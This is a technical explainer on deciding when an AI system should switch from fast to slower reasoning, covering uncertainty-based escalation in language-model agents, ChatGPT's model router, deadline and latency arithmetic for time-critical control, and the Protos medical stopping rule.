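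Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, study this choice for language-model agents, which have to decide when to stop exploring and commit to an answer. For example, an agent that is unsure about code it has written should test it, because a test shows how the program actually behaves and rereading the code doesn't. The test is worth running if the time it takes is small compared with the harm from a bug, but testing every trivial line would waste time.

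Extra computation may help an agent with a complicated instruction, but it can't reveal what somebody wanted when they sent an empty one. *Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents* examines whether an agent should commit to its interpretation of an instruction, abstain, or use more computation to control each step. The test uses a simulated grid world, and some of the instructions are ambiguous, conflicting, invalid or empty. The measures include how often the agent commits to a wrong goal and how often it abstains.

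### Setting a threshold from a budget

Designers often know how much computing they can use but can't assign a value to *L*. Chow's alternative criterion for this situation is to make as few errors as possible at a fixed rejection rate. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that make a long series of decisions.

They tested it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it in its place, and in MiniGrid, where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An episode fails if the agent hasn't finished within 50 steps. At each step, a small model writes out its reasoning and then selects an action in a separate call. If its uncertainty about the action is above the threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. Both models reason in text,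 so escalating means switching to a stronger model, and even the default is slower than choosing an action without writing out reasoning first.

The threshold comes from a procedure that doesn't use the large model at all.

1. The small model plays 100 practice episodes alone, and the researchers record its uncertainty at every step.
2. They choose a budget, in this case an average of five large-model calls per episode.
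3. They treat each recorded uncertainty value as a possible threshold and count how many calls it would have caused.
4. They keep the value that comes closest to the budget.

Setting the threshold from a budget works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, but it ignores the stakes. The budget still implies how bad an error is compared with an escalation. If it produced a confidence threshold of 0.90 and slow reasoning were always right, that threshold would be the best choice only if an error were ten times as bad as an escalation. The same threshold would apply to a step that wastes one move and a step that walks the agent into lava. A high-risk system would need higher thresholds for its most dangerous actions.

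In ALFWorld, the agent made 3.6 large-model calls per episode, fewer than its budget allowed. The small model worked alone in the practice episodes, but in the real test, help from the large model changed the situations the small model faced afterwards. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration with escalation switched on.

#### Uncertainty about the action

The researchers also had to choose which text to measure, the reasoning or the action. They had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps from the practice episodes, 1,555 as correct and 856 as incorrect. They then checked how well three measures separated the correct steps from the incorrect ones. Mean token entropy averages the entropy of the tokens in a text. Sequence probability multiplies the tokens' probabilities, and perplexity adjusts that product for the text's length.

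| Measure | AUROC for the action | AUROC for the reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 |

The difference probably arises because a thought can be worded in many equally good ways, while the action must be one of a short list of commands. The model can therefore be unsure about the next word of its reasoning even when it is sure what to do. The difference is small for sequence probability, so the advantage of measuring the action depends partly on the measure. Methods that compared several sampled actions had AUROCs of 0.545–0.671, despite needing extra runs of the model.

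Even an AUROC of 0.71 is modest, and the labels came from a model told to mark down repetition, wandering and irrelevant actions. The AUROC therefore measures how well uncertainty detects unhelpful steps, which may differ from how well it detects dangerous ones.

#### Comparison with random escalation

These are the main results with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. The calls and costs are for all 400 ALFWorld episodes.

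| Setup | ALFWorld success | Large-model calls | Cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Random escalation | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Escalation by perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, escalation by perplexity matched the large model with about 15% as many large-model calls and at a little over a third of the cost. Its apparent lead over GPT-5.2 is small enough to be chance. In MiniGrid, it closed most of the gap.

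Random escalation alone produced 8.7 of the 12.5 percentage points gained in ALFWorld, so most of the improvement came from using the large model occasionally, whatever the timing. One good step may be enough to get a stuck agent moving again. Choosing the steps by uncertainty added another 3.8 points, which isn't much compared with the standard deviations of the two results (1.1 and 2.6 points). The evidence for using uncertainty is stronger than this one comparison suggests, because Piatrashyn and colleagues report that it beat random escalation for every combination of models and tasks. In MiniGrid, it also needed fewer calls (697 versus 892).

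Escalation by uncertainty cost more than random escalation in ALFWorld. The small model became more uncertain as it got deeper into a failing episode, so the calls came later, when the prompt contained a longer history. In high-risk uses, uncertainty may rise only after the harmful step. A late call can help an agent that has searched the wrong cupboards, but it can't undo a drug dose or a deleted database.

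A preliminary test also shows how much *q* depends on the conditions. With the whole MiniGrid map visible, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 92.5% of episodes and the smaller Qwen3-80B in 85.5%. With part of the map hidden, their success rates fell to 20.1% and 63.0% respectively, so escalating to the larger model would probably have made the agent worse. The task was still possible, since GPT-5.2 reached 86.5%, but the agent had to explore to find what it couldn't see. A designer who had measured *q* only on the full map would have chosen an escalation route that fails when information is missing.

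### Judging the request instead of the answer

Some routers choose between fast and slow processing before either has produced an answer. This avoids a fast attempt that the system would later discard, but the router can't check the answer for signs of error.

Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models*, trained a router that relies mainly on features of the request. The router estimates how strongly the given facts predict the required conclusion, how many subject areas the question covers, and how many people or groups the decision affects. It also measures uncertainty from the model's confidence in its possible responses, so it is partly a confidence method.

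| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 72.3% | 145 |
| Always slow | 78.9% | 342 |
| Confidence threshold | 75.1% | 234 |
| Learned router | 81.4% | 226 |

Slow reasoning raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on average. By the rule above, using it on every question would be worthwhile only if one error were worse than about 15 escalations. A router can do better by selecting the questions where slow reasoning helps more.

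Removing the uncertainty measure lowered the learned router's accuracy to 76.2%, a larger drop than removing any other single feature caused. A confidence threshold alone gives a similar result, which suggests the two kinds of information work best together. The router still sent 4.5% of questions to fast processing when they needed slow reasoning. Some of these became complicated only after work had begun, and a router that uses only the request will often miss such cases.

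These results need confirmation before anyone relies on them. The router was more accurate than using slow reasoning for every question, which is possible only if the fast process was right on some questions that ordinary slow reasoning got wrong, or if the router's own slow process was better than ordinary slow reasoning. The paper's printed formula for adjusting the threshold is also wrong, because it makes the router use slow reasoning less often when slow reasoning is more accurate.

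### What happened to ChatGPT's router

In 2025, OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT that chose between a fast chat model and a reasoning model based on the conversation. That September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

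Later that month, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that OpenAI had started testing the system. It chose separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. This amounts to a rule based on stakes, because a bad response to someone in crisis could do so much harm that even a small gain in quality would justify slower reasoning.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) credits the update with reducing inadequate responses in such conversations by 65–80%. BleepingComputer's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* quotes OpenAI as saying that the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these questions. ChatGPT therefore began sending them to the fast model. In the terms of the rule, *q* had become equal to *p*, so slower reasoning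 added delay without improving the responses. This was OpenAI's own assessment, and two models that do equally well on average may still differ on individual messages.

The router for ordinary difficult questions did not last as well. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for users on the Free and Go plans on 11 December 2025. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had increased free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. Many users evidently preferred a quick answer. This preference can be sensible for everyday questions, because *L* is small and waiting is annoying, but it is poor evidence about what a high-risk system should do.

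Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching based on question difficulty until 14 September 2026, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced its retirement. These subscribers now have to select more reasoning themselves when they want it for a hard question. The same announcement states that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", but does not name the model it switches to.

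### Models that set their own amount of thinking

A model that controls the length of its own reasoning doesn't need a separate router. It writes reasoning tokens until it produces an end marker, then writes the answer. Developers can train it with a reward for each right answer minus a small penalty for each token. More reasoning is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra tokens. This is the same comparison as before, with the reward in place of *L* and the token penalty in place of *c*.

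Training may give every question the same reward, which is a weakness for high-risk decisions. The model then learns to think longer when a question is harder, but not when a mistake would do more harm. A dose calculation that looks easy would get little checking, even if an error could kill the patient. Developers could make the reward depend on the stakes, or use an outside rule that requires a minimum amount of reasoning for certain decisions. The outside rule is easier to inspect because the model's learned stopping point has no visible threshold.

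Users can also set how much a model thinks. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider for this and announced a Think button for Free and Go users. In October, it introduced a version of GPT-6 that can start answering while it is still thinking and add findings later. Readers get something useful sooner and can change their minds when the rest arrives. This would be a bad way to control an infusion pump, because nobody can take back a delivered dose.

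## Working out how much time there is

The escalation rule covers cases that can wait. For urgent cases, the system also has to estimate how much time is available and compare it with how long slower reasoning takes.

### The last moment for the fallback

The deadline for thinking is the last moment at which the fallback can still start and succeed. This comes before the harm itself, so

time available = time to harm − time the fallback needs − overhead.

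Overhead includes processing the camera image, stopping the reasoner and sending the command to the brakes.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) detects a stationary object 120 metres ahead, which it would hit in 6 seconds. Its fallback is to brake at 4 m/s². Stopping takes 50 metres, which the car would cover in 2.5 seconds at its current speed. With 0.3 seconds of overhead, the time available for reasoning is 6 − 2.5 − 0.3 = 3.2 seconds. A system that treated the full 6 seconds as thinking time might reach the right answer after 5 seconds, when the car has only 20 of the 50 metres it needs to stop.

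A controller monitoring an overheating laboratory reaction also has to subtract the time the cooling system needs to take effect. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, allows for the time it takes to notice a hazard. The copy published by Lexploria requires the system to avoid certain collisions with a car that cuts in, provided the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

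### Why the slowest runs matter

A reasoner with a median time of 2 seconds usually finishes within the 3.2 seconds available, but the median doesn't show how long its slower runs take. If its 99th percentile is 9 seconds and its times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for durations with a few very long cases, about 23% of runs would take too long. A reasoner with a median of 2.8 seconds and a 99th percentile of 3.1 would typically be slower but would overrun less than 1% of the time.

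A timer outside the reasoner can start the fallback after 3.2 seconds whether or not the reasoner has finished, so the car still stops after an overrun, although the reasoning is wasted. Without a timer, the car loses its chance to stop whenever the reasoner overruns. If each overrun then causes a loss of 100, the average loss per decision from overruns is 23 for the reasoner with the 2-second median and less than 1 for the steadier reasoner.

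The higher the stakes, the smaller the share of overruns a system can tolerate. If reasoning gains 1 unit and losing the fallback does 1,000 units of harm, overruns have to be rarer than about one in a thousand, so even the 99th percentile is too lenient a test. Designers would need several thousand timed runs under realistic load to check that overruns are this rare.

A language model's running time depends largely on how much it writes and how busy its servers are. *GoodServe* (2026) describes a system that estimates both. The type of task is the best predictor of length, since a database request usually needs a short output and a coding request a long one. Speed is harder to predict because it depends on the other requests the server is processing.

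An estimate can also improve while the model is writing. *OUTLETS* (2026) contrasts predictions from the prompt alone with predictions that use the partial output. The latter let a scheduler react when a request runs longer than expected. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) estimated the number of remaining tokens with a simple probe of a model's internal activity. The probe's error was 12–43% lower than a statistical baseline's on natural-language datasets. When the model wrote "Wait" and retracted something, the predicted length rose by more than 70 tokens on average. A system could use such a jump to start its fallback early, though it would still have to convert tokens into seconds at the current speed.

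### Hard deadlines and gradual losses

The braking car has a hard deadline. Thinking for 3.1 seconds does almost no harm, but after 3.3 seconds braking can no longer prevent the collision. In other cases, every bit of delay does some harm. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) distinguishes these two patterns and adds a third, in which the decision-maker has only a probability distribution for when the deadline will arrive.

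*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading simulation in which faster agents get better prices, an advantage that shrinks linearly as response time increases. A slow trade can still be worth making, and a fast one can lose money if the agent misreads the market. Moderately faster responses increased the daily yield, but speeding up further reduced it because the models became too inaccurate.

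Some decisions combine a gradual loss with a hard deadline. A patient bleeding into the abdomen gets worse with every minute, and eventually surgery can no longer help. A system that considered only the final deadline might spend 50 of the last 60 minutes refining a diagnosis while the patient got worse. A system that treated a hard deadline as a gradual loss would make the opposite mistake, judging each extra second to be nearly harmless until it was too late to use the fallback. The system therefore has to identify the pattern of loss before it can use a mathematical model of declining value to decide how long to think.

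### Measures from driving

Driving researchers have many measures of how close a situation is to a crash. The best known is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. A survey, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), defines it and several measures that are more useful for setting a thinking deadline. The last column applies them to the car 120 metres from a stationary object, assuming a swerve would take 1 second.

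| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Time until the predicted paths meet, or infinity if they never do | 6 s |
| Worst time to collision | Shortest time to collision over all the movements both road users could make | Under 6 s, since the car could speed up |
| Time to brake | Latest moment at which braking still avoids the collision | 3.5 s |
| Time to steer | Latest moment at which steering still avoids it | 5 s |
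| Time to react | Latest moment at which any manoeuvre on a chosen list still avoids it | 5 s |

The time available equals the time to react minus overhead only if the car can safely perform every manoeuvre on the list. If there is a cyclist in the next lane, the car can't safely swerve, so it has to calculate the time available from the time to brake instead. Using the time to react would overestimate its thinking time by 1.5 seconds.

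The deadline also changes with speed. *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a system that recalculates the deadline from the car's speed whenever sensor data arrive. To keep this manageable, the system divides the possible deadlines into bands and guarantees that it will meet the shortest deadline in the current band. Any rounding error therefore leaves the car with more time than planned.

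Errors in perception are harder to contain. If the object is really 108 metres away, the car has 2.6 seconds, so an error of 10% of the estimated distance removes 19% of the time available. The effect grows as the car gets closer. At an estimated 66 metres, the car has 0.5 seconds, and the same percentage error removes two thirds of it. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the original 3.2 seconds falls to 1.7. A cautious system would therefore calculate its deadline from the shortest plausible distance and the weakest plausible braking.

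The measures also depend on predictions of how other road users will move. According to the survey, time to collision is much less valid at intersections for most prediction models. A small error in a predicted path can change the prediction from a collision in 3 seconds to no collision, which gives an infinite time to collision. A system that can't tell what an object is will also have more trouble predicting how it will move. The time estimate can therefore be least reliable in the cases where low confidence would lead the system to choose slow reasoning.

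### Two ways to misjudge urgency

*False urgency* means treating a decision as urgent when there was time to think. The system loses the benefit of reasoning and may use a fallback unnecessarily. *Missed urgency* means treating an urgent decision as one that can wait, and the system may lose the chance to use the fallback.

Let *u* be the probability that the decision is urgent, *G* the gain from reasoning if there is time, and *M* the loss from missing the fallback. The system should treat the decision as urgent when *uM* > (1 − *u*)*G*, or

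*u* > *G*/(*G* + *M*).

With *G* = 2 and *M* = 98, a 2% chance of urgency is enough to justify a quick response. If careful diagnosis would greatly improve a patient's treatment and a short delay would do only moderate harm, *G* and *M* might both be 30, which raises the threshold to 50%.

An unnecessary fallback can itself cause harm, which the system should add to *G*. Hard braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision. UNECE (2021), the UN commission behind many vehicle rules, requires designers of emergency braking systems to minimise false warnings and avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent. This requirement is a problem for measures such as worst time to collision, which can flag every dangerous situation but also many harmless ones. People can also create false urgency deliberately, for example by inventing a deadline to stop a system from checking a request.

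### When the deadline is uncertain

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the harm is 6 seconds away and a 20% chance that it is 4 seconds away, because another driver may speed up. With the same fallback and overhead as before, the time available is either 3.2 or 1.2 seconds. The average is 2.8 seconds, but a car that set aside 2.8 seconds for reasoning would brake too late in a fifth of cases.

The car should instead plan for 1.2 seconds and keep watching the other driver. If the driver clearly isn't speeding up by then, the car can extend its deadline to 3.2 seconds. If doubt remains, the rule for *u* applies with a 20% chance of urgency, so the car should start the fallback when *M* is more than four times *G*. Easing off the accelerator while it computes may also gain some time.

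A system may not know when a problem began. Horvitz and Seiver point out that this matters when harm doesn't build up at a steady rate. Another ten minutes may make little difference to a patient who started bleeding five minutes ago but could kill one who started an hour ago. The system should therefore average the harm from further delay over the plausible starting times. If it counted from the moment it noticed the problem, it would underestimate that harm.

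### Language models' sense of time

A system that chooses between fast and slow answers also needs an estimate of how long its own reasoning will take. Language models have no direct way to determine this. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 seconds on a consumer one, but the model can't detect which chip it is running on.

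Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates of two smaller open models had no significant correlation with their actual times. One of them, OLMo3-7B, underestimated the hardest tasks at 0.39 times the actual time.

In the braking example, a model that overestimated its reasoning time sixfold would predict 12 seconds for a process that takes 2, and would skip useful reasoning that it had time to finish. A model that underestimated as badly as OLMo3-7B would predict 3.1 seconds for a process that takes 8, and would start reasoning that could not finish in time.

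Newer models still make large errors when forecasting how long a task will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as agents on 222 tasks. The agents' forecasts were typically wrong by factors of 2.6, 3.8 and 2.9 respectively, and most were too high. The agents were much better at estimating afterwards how long a task had taken, as long as they could see timestamps and other clues. Without these clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38.

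Keeping to a requested time was a separate skill. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. In one run with a 75-second request, Fable thought for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after fifteen. The agents were told to work for the full period, so a slight overrun was not a missed deadline. The requests ranged from a minute to 60 hours, so the results are weak evidence about decisions that have to be made in seconds.

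*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. Six models judged which of two replies had taken longer to generate, and were right 67–92% of the time without any explicit clues about time. But the researchers had told the models that the same model wrote both replies at a constant speed, so they could answer correctly by choosing the longer text. This shows that models can link length to time, but not that they can sense time passing.

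Telling a model how much time remains helps, though not reliably. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when they were told the remaining time at every turn. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was on turns instead of minutes, so the failures did not come from an inability to negotiate. The effect of time reminders varied with the model and the wording.

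Measured running times are a better basis for a forecast than a model's guess. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict other models' running times from descriptions of the hardware and the job. On 16 test configurations, two open models underestimated the time by 90% and 99% on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, but its average error was still 4.5 times that of a simple statistical model fitted to 32 measured configurations. When Claude was shown five measured examples, its error fell enough that the test could no longer clearly distinguish its accuracy from the statistical model's. A high-risk system should therefore forecast its reasoning time from logged runs on its own hardware, and use a timer outside the model to start the fallback.

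## Weighing further thought against the cost of delay

Even when a reasoner can finish before the deadline, it may not be worth running, because the delay can increase the expected loss by more than the reasoning reduces it. The expected value of computation is the expected loss from acting now minus the expected loss from acting after more reasoning, where the second loss includes any harm caused by the delay. A positive value favours continuing. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, a study of theorem-proving programs, calls this difference the *net* value because it accounts for the harm from delay.

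Further reasoning is useful only if it might change the action. Suppose a doctor would give an antibiotic whenever the probability of infection is above 20%, and currently estimates it at 70%. If another minute of thought could only move that estimate to between 60% and 80%, the doctor would give the antibiotic either way, so the extra minute wouldn't improve the decision even if it made the doctor more certain.

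Horvitz and Seiver call the loss from waiting the *expected cost of delayed action*. It is the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later, given the same evidence. The developers of Vista, a monitoring system for NASA's Mission Control, originally used this measure to decide which information to show controllers first. The measure assumes that somebody will choose the best action after the delay, so the expected loss is larger if they might misdiagnose the problem.

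### One decision and three routes

Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of 100 and the fallback causes a loss of 12. The fast answer has 80% confidence, and 5 seconds of reasoning would raise accuracy to 95%. Acting now has an expected loss of 20. Reasoning first has an expected loss of 5 from the remaining errors, plus the loss from the 5-second delay.

| Cost of delay per second | Act now | Reason for 5 s | Fall back | Best route |
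|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 12 | Reason |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 12 | Reason |
| 1.4 | 20 | 12 | 12 | Reason or fall back |
| 4 | 20 | 25 | 12 | Fall back |

Reasoning is the best route until each second of delay adds 1.4 to the loss, and above that rate the fallback is best. A system without a fallback should still choose reasoning at rates up to 3 per second, because its only alternative is a fast answer with an expected loss of 20.

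If the fast answer has 95% confidence instead, acting at once has an expected loss of 5 and is the best option whenever delay adds any loss. The confidence needed to act at once falls as the loss per second of delay rises. If the slow answer is always 95% accurate, the system needs 95% confidence when delay adds no loss and 90% when it adds 1 per second. At 1.4 per second, the threshold reaches 88%. It falls no further because a fast answer with less than 88% confidence is worse than the fallback.

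The table assumes that the system has to use the slow answer once it has one. But reasoning may show which answers are still doubtful. Suppose 90% of cases end with 99% confidence and 10% with 59%, which still averages 95%. Taking the fallback in the doubtful cases cuts the loss after reasoning from 5 to 2.1, so reasoning is worthwhile until delay costs almost 2 per second. The system can do this only if the fallback is still available after 5 seconds.

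A constant penalty per second poorly models a hard deadline. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) measured the effect of delay on a simulated inspection line, where each part reaches a diverter 400 milliseconds after the camera and passes by default if no decision has arrived. A reference controller's loss stayed at 0.03 per part for delays of up to 380 milliseconds and was 7.52 per part for delays of 400 milliseconds or more. A learned controller began to lose value before the deadline because its slowest responses under load took about 67 milliseconds, although its median response took under 4 milliseconds.

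With a deadline like this, delay is harmful mostly because reasoning might overrun. In the three-route example, suppose delay does no harm before the deadline but an overrun causes the full loss of 100. The fallback is then better than reasoning if the chance of an overrun exceeds about 7%. If an outside timer starts the fallback, an overrun causes a loss of only 12. Reasoning is then better than an immediate fallback whenever it has any chance of finishing, as long as the answers that arrive in time are still 95% accurate.

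### How Protos decides when to stop

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, an experimental system that repeatedly weighs the benefit of further reasoning against the harm of delay in medical emergencies. It uses belief networks, which link diseases, symptoms and measurements through probabilities. An exact calculation can take a long time, so Protos breaks it into parts and starts with those that matter most. Each finished part narrows the range in which the probability of a disease must lie.

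1. Protos treats every probability in the current range as equally likely. If it had to act now, it would choose the best action for the midpoint.
2. It estimates how much one more step of inference would narrow the range. For each possible result, it finds the best action and values the outcome as it would be after the delay.
3. It averages these values and subtracts the value of acting now. The result is the expected value of computation for that step.
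4. If the result is positive, Protos runs the step and returns to the start of the loop. If it is zero or negative, Protos stops and takes the best action for the midpoint.

Protos can also stop when the same action is best for every probability left in the range, because that proves its answer.

The estimate covers only one step ahead and is based on Protos acting immediately afterwards. This keeps the calculation short, which matters because time spent deciding whether to think also delays treatment. Protos includes that time in the cost.

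To measure the harm of delay, Horvitz and Rutledge ask a decision-maker to imagine a treatment that would end the emergency completely but carries a risk of instant, painless death. The worse the expected outcome of ordinary treatment, the more risk the person should accept. If the acceptable risk rises by 20 in a million when ordinary treatment comes a minute later, that minute of delay is equivalent to 20 *micromorts*, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Rutledge, an emergency physician, provided the medical judgements. Protos can adjust its estimate of how quickly delay causes harm for a patient's age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.

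### A treatment threshold that moves

Protos uses two main models of how an outcome loses value with delay. If *V*₀ is the value of acting immediately, the value after time *t* is

*V*₀*e*^(−*kt*)  (exponential)  or  *V*₀ − *at*, but never below zero  (linear).

The exponential model removes the same proportion of the remaining value each second, and the linear model removes the same amount.

The decline in value changes how much evidence is needed to justify treatment. Let *p* now be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who has it and *D* the harm of treating one who doesn't, both compared with giving no treatment. Treatment is the better choice when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or

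*p* > *p*\* = *D*/(*B* + *D*).

If *B* is 60 and *D* is 40, *p*\* is 0.40. Once delay has halved the benefit, *p*\* is 40/70, or 0.57. Treatment now helps a patient who needs it less, but is just as dangerous for one who doesn't, so the evidence has to be stronger. If the benefit falls to zero, *p*\* reaches 1 and no amount of evidence justifies the treatment. Horvitz and Rutledge write in one sentence that the better action switches away from treatment as the disease becomes more likely, but this is a slip, and their cases follow the correct rule.

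The same numbers can illustrate one pass through the loop. Suppose the probability lies between 0.20 and 0.50. The midpoint is 0.35, so Protos would not treat if it acted now. Another 20 seconds of inference would show which half of the range contains the probability. The midpoints of the halves are 0.275 and 0.425, so Protos would treat only if the probability were in the upper half. Treatment would then gain 0.425 × 60 − 0.575 × 40 = 2.5 if delay did no harm. The two halves are equally likely, so the extra inference would be worth half of that, or 1.25.

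With a decay constant *k* of 0.001 per second, the benefit of treatment falls from 60 to 58.8 during the step. The step is worth about 1.0, so Protos continues. With a constant of 0.008 per second, the benefit falls to 51.1, and treatment would no longer be worthwhile even in the upper half. The step can't change the action, so Protos stops.

### Two emergencies at two levels of urgency

Horvitz and Rutledge ran Protos on a cardiac problem and a respiratory one, each in a more urgent and a less urgent version. The cardiac patient suddenly has very low blood pressure and a very fast heartbeat. The cause is either congestive heart failure, in which a weakened heart pumps poorly, or hypovolaemia, a dangerous loss of blood volume. Treating heart failure removes fluid from the body and treating hypovolaemia adds it, so the wrong choice could kill the patient. The respiratory patient may need a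 dangerous ventilation treatment or have a minor problem.

| Case | Reasoning time | Why Protos stopped | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac, decay constant 0.001 | 115 s | It had proved its answer | Treat for heart failure |
| Cardiac, decay constant 0.008 | 30 s | Another step was not worth the delay | Treat for heart failure |
| Respiratory, less critical | 40 s | It had proved its answer | Do not ventilate |
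| Respiratory, more critical | 20 s | Another step was not worth the delay | Do not ventilate |

The higher cardiac decay constant reflects a fall in the patient's blood pressure. At the lower constant, treatment for heart failure keeps 89% of its value after 115 seconds. At the higher constant, it would keep 79% after 30 seconds but only 40% after 115. Saving that time therefore greatly benefits the sicker patient, even though Protos had to act on an unproven answer.

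The more urgent version of each problem led to the same recommendation as the less urgent one. Horvitz and Rutledge warn that stopping early doesn't always give the same answer as a complete analysis, but they also found many cases in which the best policy was to act after a small fraction of the full calculation. The problems were simplified, and the results show how the rule behaves, not whether it would improve patients' outcomes. Other algorithms could already solve the two networks, which had 37 and 81 variables, faster than the method Protos used. The researchers chose that method because its results improve gradually and predictably.

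### Where one-step lookahead fails

A system that looks only one step ahead can stop reasoning too early if the benefit takes several steps to appear. Suppose, in the three-route example, that the first four seconds of reasoning change nothing and the fifth raises accuracy from 80% to 95%. If each second of delay adds 1 to the loss, a system that looks one second ahead calculates an added loss and no gain, so it takes the fallback and loses 12. If it looked five seconds ahead, it would calculate an expected loss of only 10 from reasoning.

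Horvitz and Rutledge found such cases, in which the value of another step became positive again after falling to zero or below. They also describe the opposite problem, in which the value of the next step can stay positive several times in a row while the expected value of the final action keeps falling. This can happen because each estimate is an average over what the step might reveal, and an unlucky run of steps can reveal little of use while the patient gets worse.

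Greater urgency sometimes made Protos reason for *longer*, because faster decay also raises the threshold *p*\* more quickly. With the earlier benefit of 60 and harm of 40, a decay constant of 0.001 raises *p*\* from 0.40 to only 0.41 in 40 seconds. If Protos has established by then that the probability is at least 0.42, that is enough to justify treatment. With a constant of 0.008, *p*\* reaches 0.48 and the same evidence is no longer enough. If the range of possible probabilities keeps narrowing around the rising threshold, another step can still seem worthwhile, so Protos keeps reasoning while the treatment loses value.

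One remedy is to compare several lengths of reasoning and choose the best, as *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making* proposes. Suppose reasoning reaches 93.5% accuracy after 3 seconds and 95% after 5, and each second of delay adds 1.5 to the loss. Five seconds of reasoning has an expected loss of 12.5, slightly worse than the fallback. Three seconds has an expected loss of 11, the lowest of the three options. A system that considered only five seconds of reasoning would have used the fallback unnecessarily.

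A more complete calculation assumes that the system will also make the best choice after the next step, including whether to keep reasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) traces this definition to Russell and Wefald, and *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes several ways earlier researchers reduced this computation, including learning in advance from past problems. Designers who know which emergencies to expect could calculate a stopping rule beforehand and store it as a table that the system can consult almost instantly.

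### Estimating the gain from a language model's reasoning

Protos could estimate the value of another step because its designers knew how quickly the range of probabilities would narrow. The benefit of another thousand tokens from a language model is much harder to predict, and the model's current confidence may be a poor guide.

*SanSi* (2026) tests a decision model that processes a question up to eight times and can give an answer after each pass. Some stopping rules ended processing when confidence reached a set level, and others when the answer had stayed the same over several passes. Neither kind beat a fixed number of passes at any setting. Confidence kept rising after the answers had settled, even when they were wrong. Wrong answers that never changed ended with an average confidence of 78%, slightly above the 76% for right answers the model had reached by changing an earlier one.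 Confidence was no use for deciding when to stop in this test, though high confidence can still help a system choose whether to start reasoning.

Designers can measure the gain more directly. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes giving a model randomly chosen reasoning budgets on the same question and measuring how its chance of being right changes. Random assignment is important because models often write more on hard questions, so long reasoning might appear to cause mistakes in ordinary logs. Repeating the experiment for each type of decision would provide measured accuracies at 1, 3 and 5 seconds to replace those assumed in the earlier calculations.

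A system can also learn from past reasoning when to stop. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, cut an agent's recorded reasoning at various points and checked whether the action it would take there matched the one it chose after reasoning in full. They used the results to train a small component that monitors the reasoning as it appears and decides when to stop it. With this component, one model used 42% fewer reasoning tokens per episode in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with similar success.

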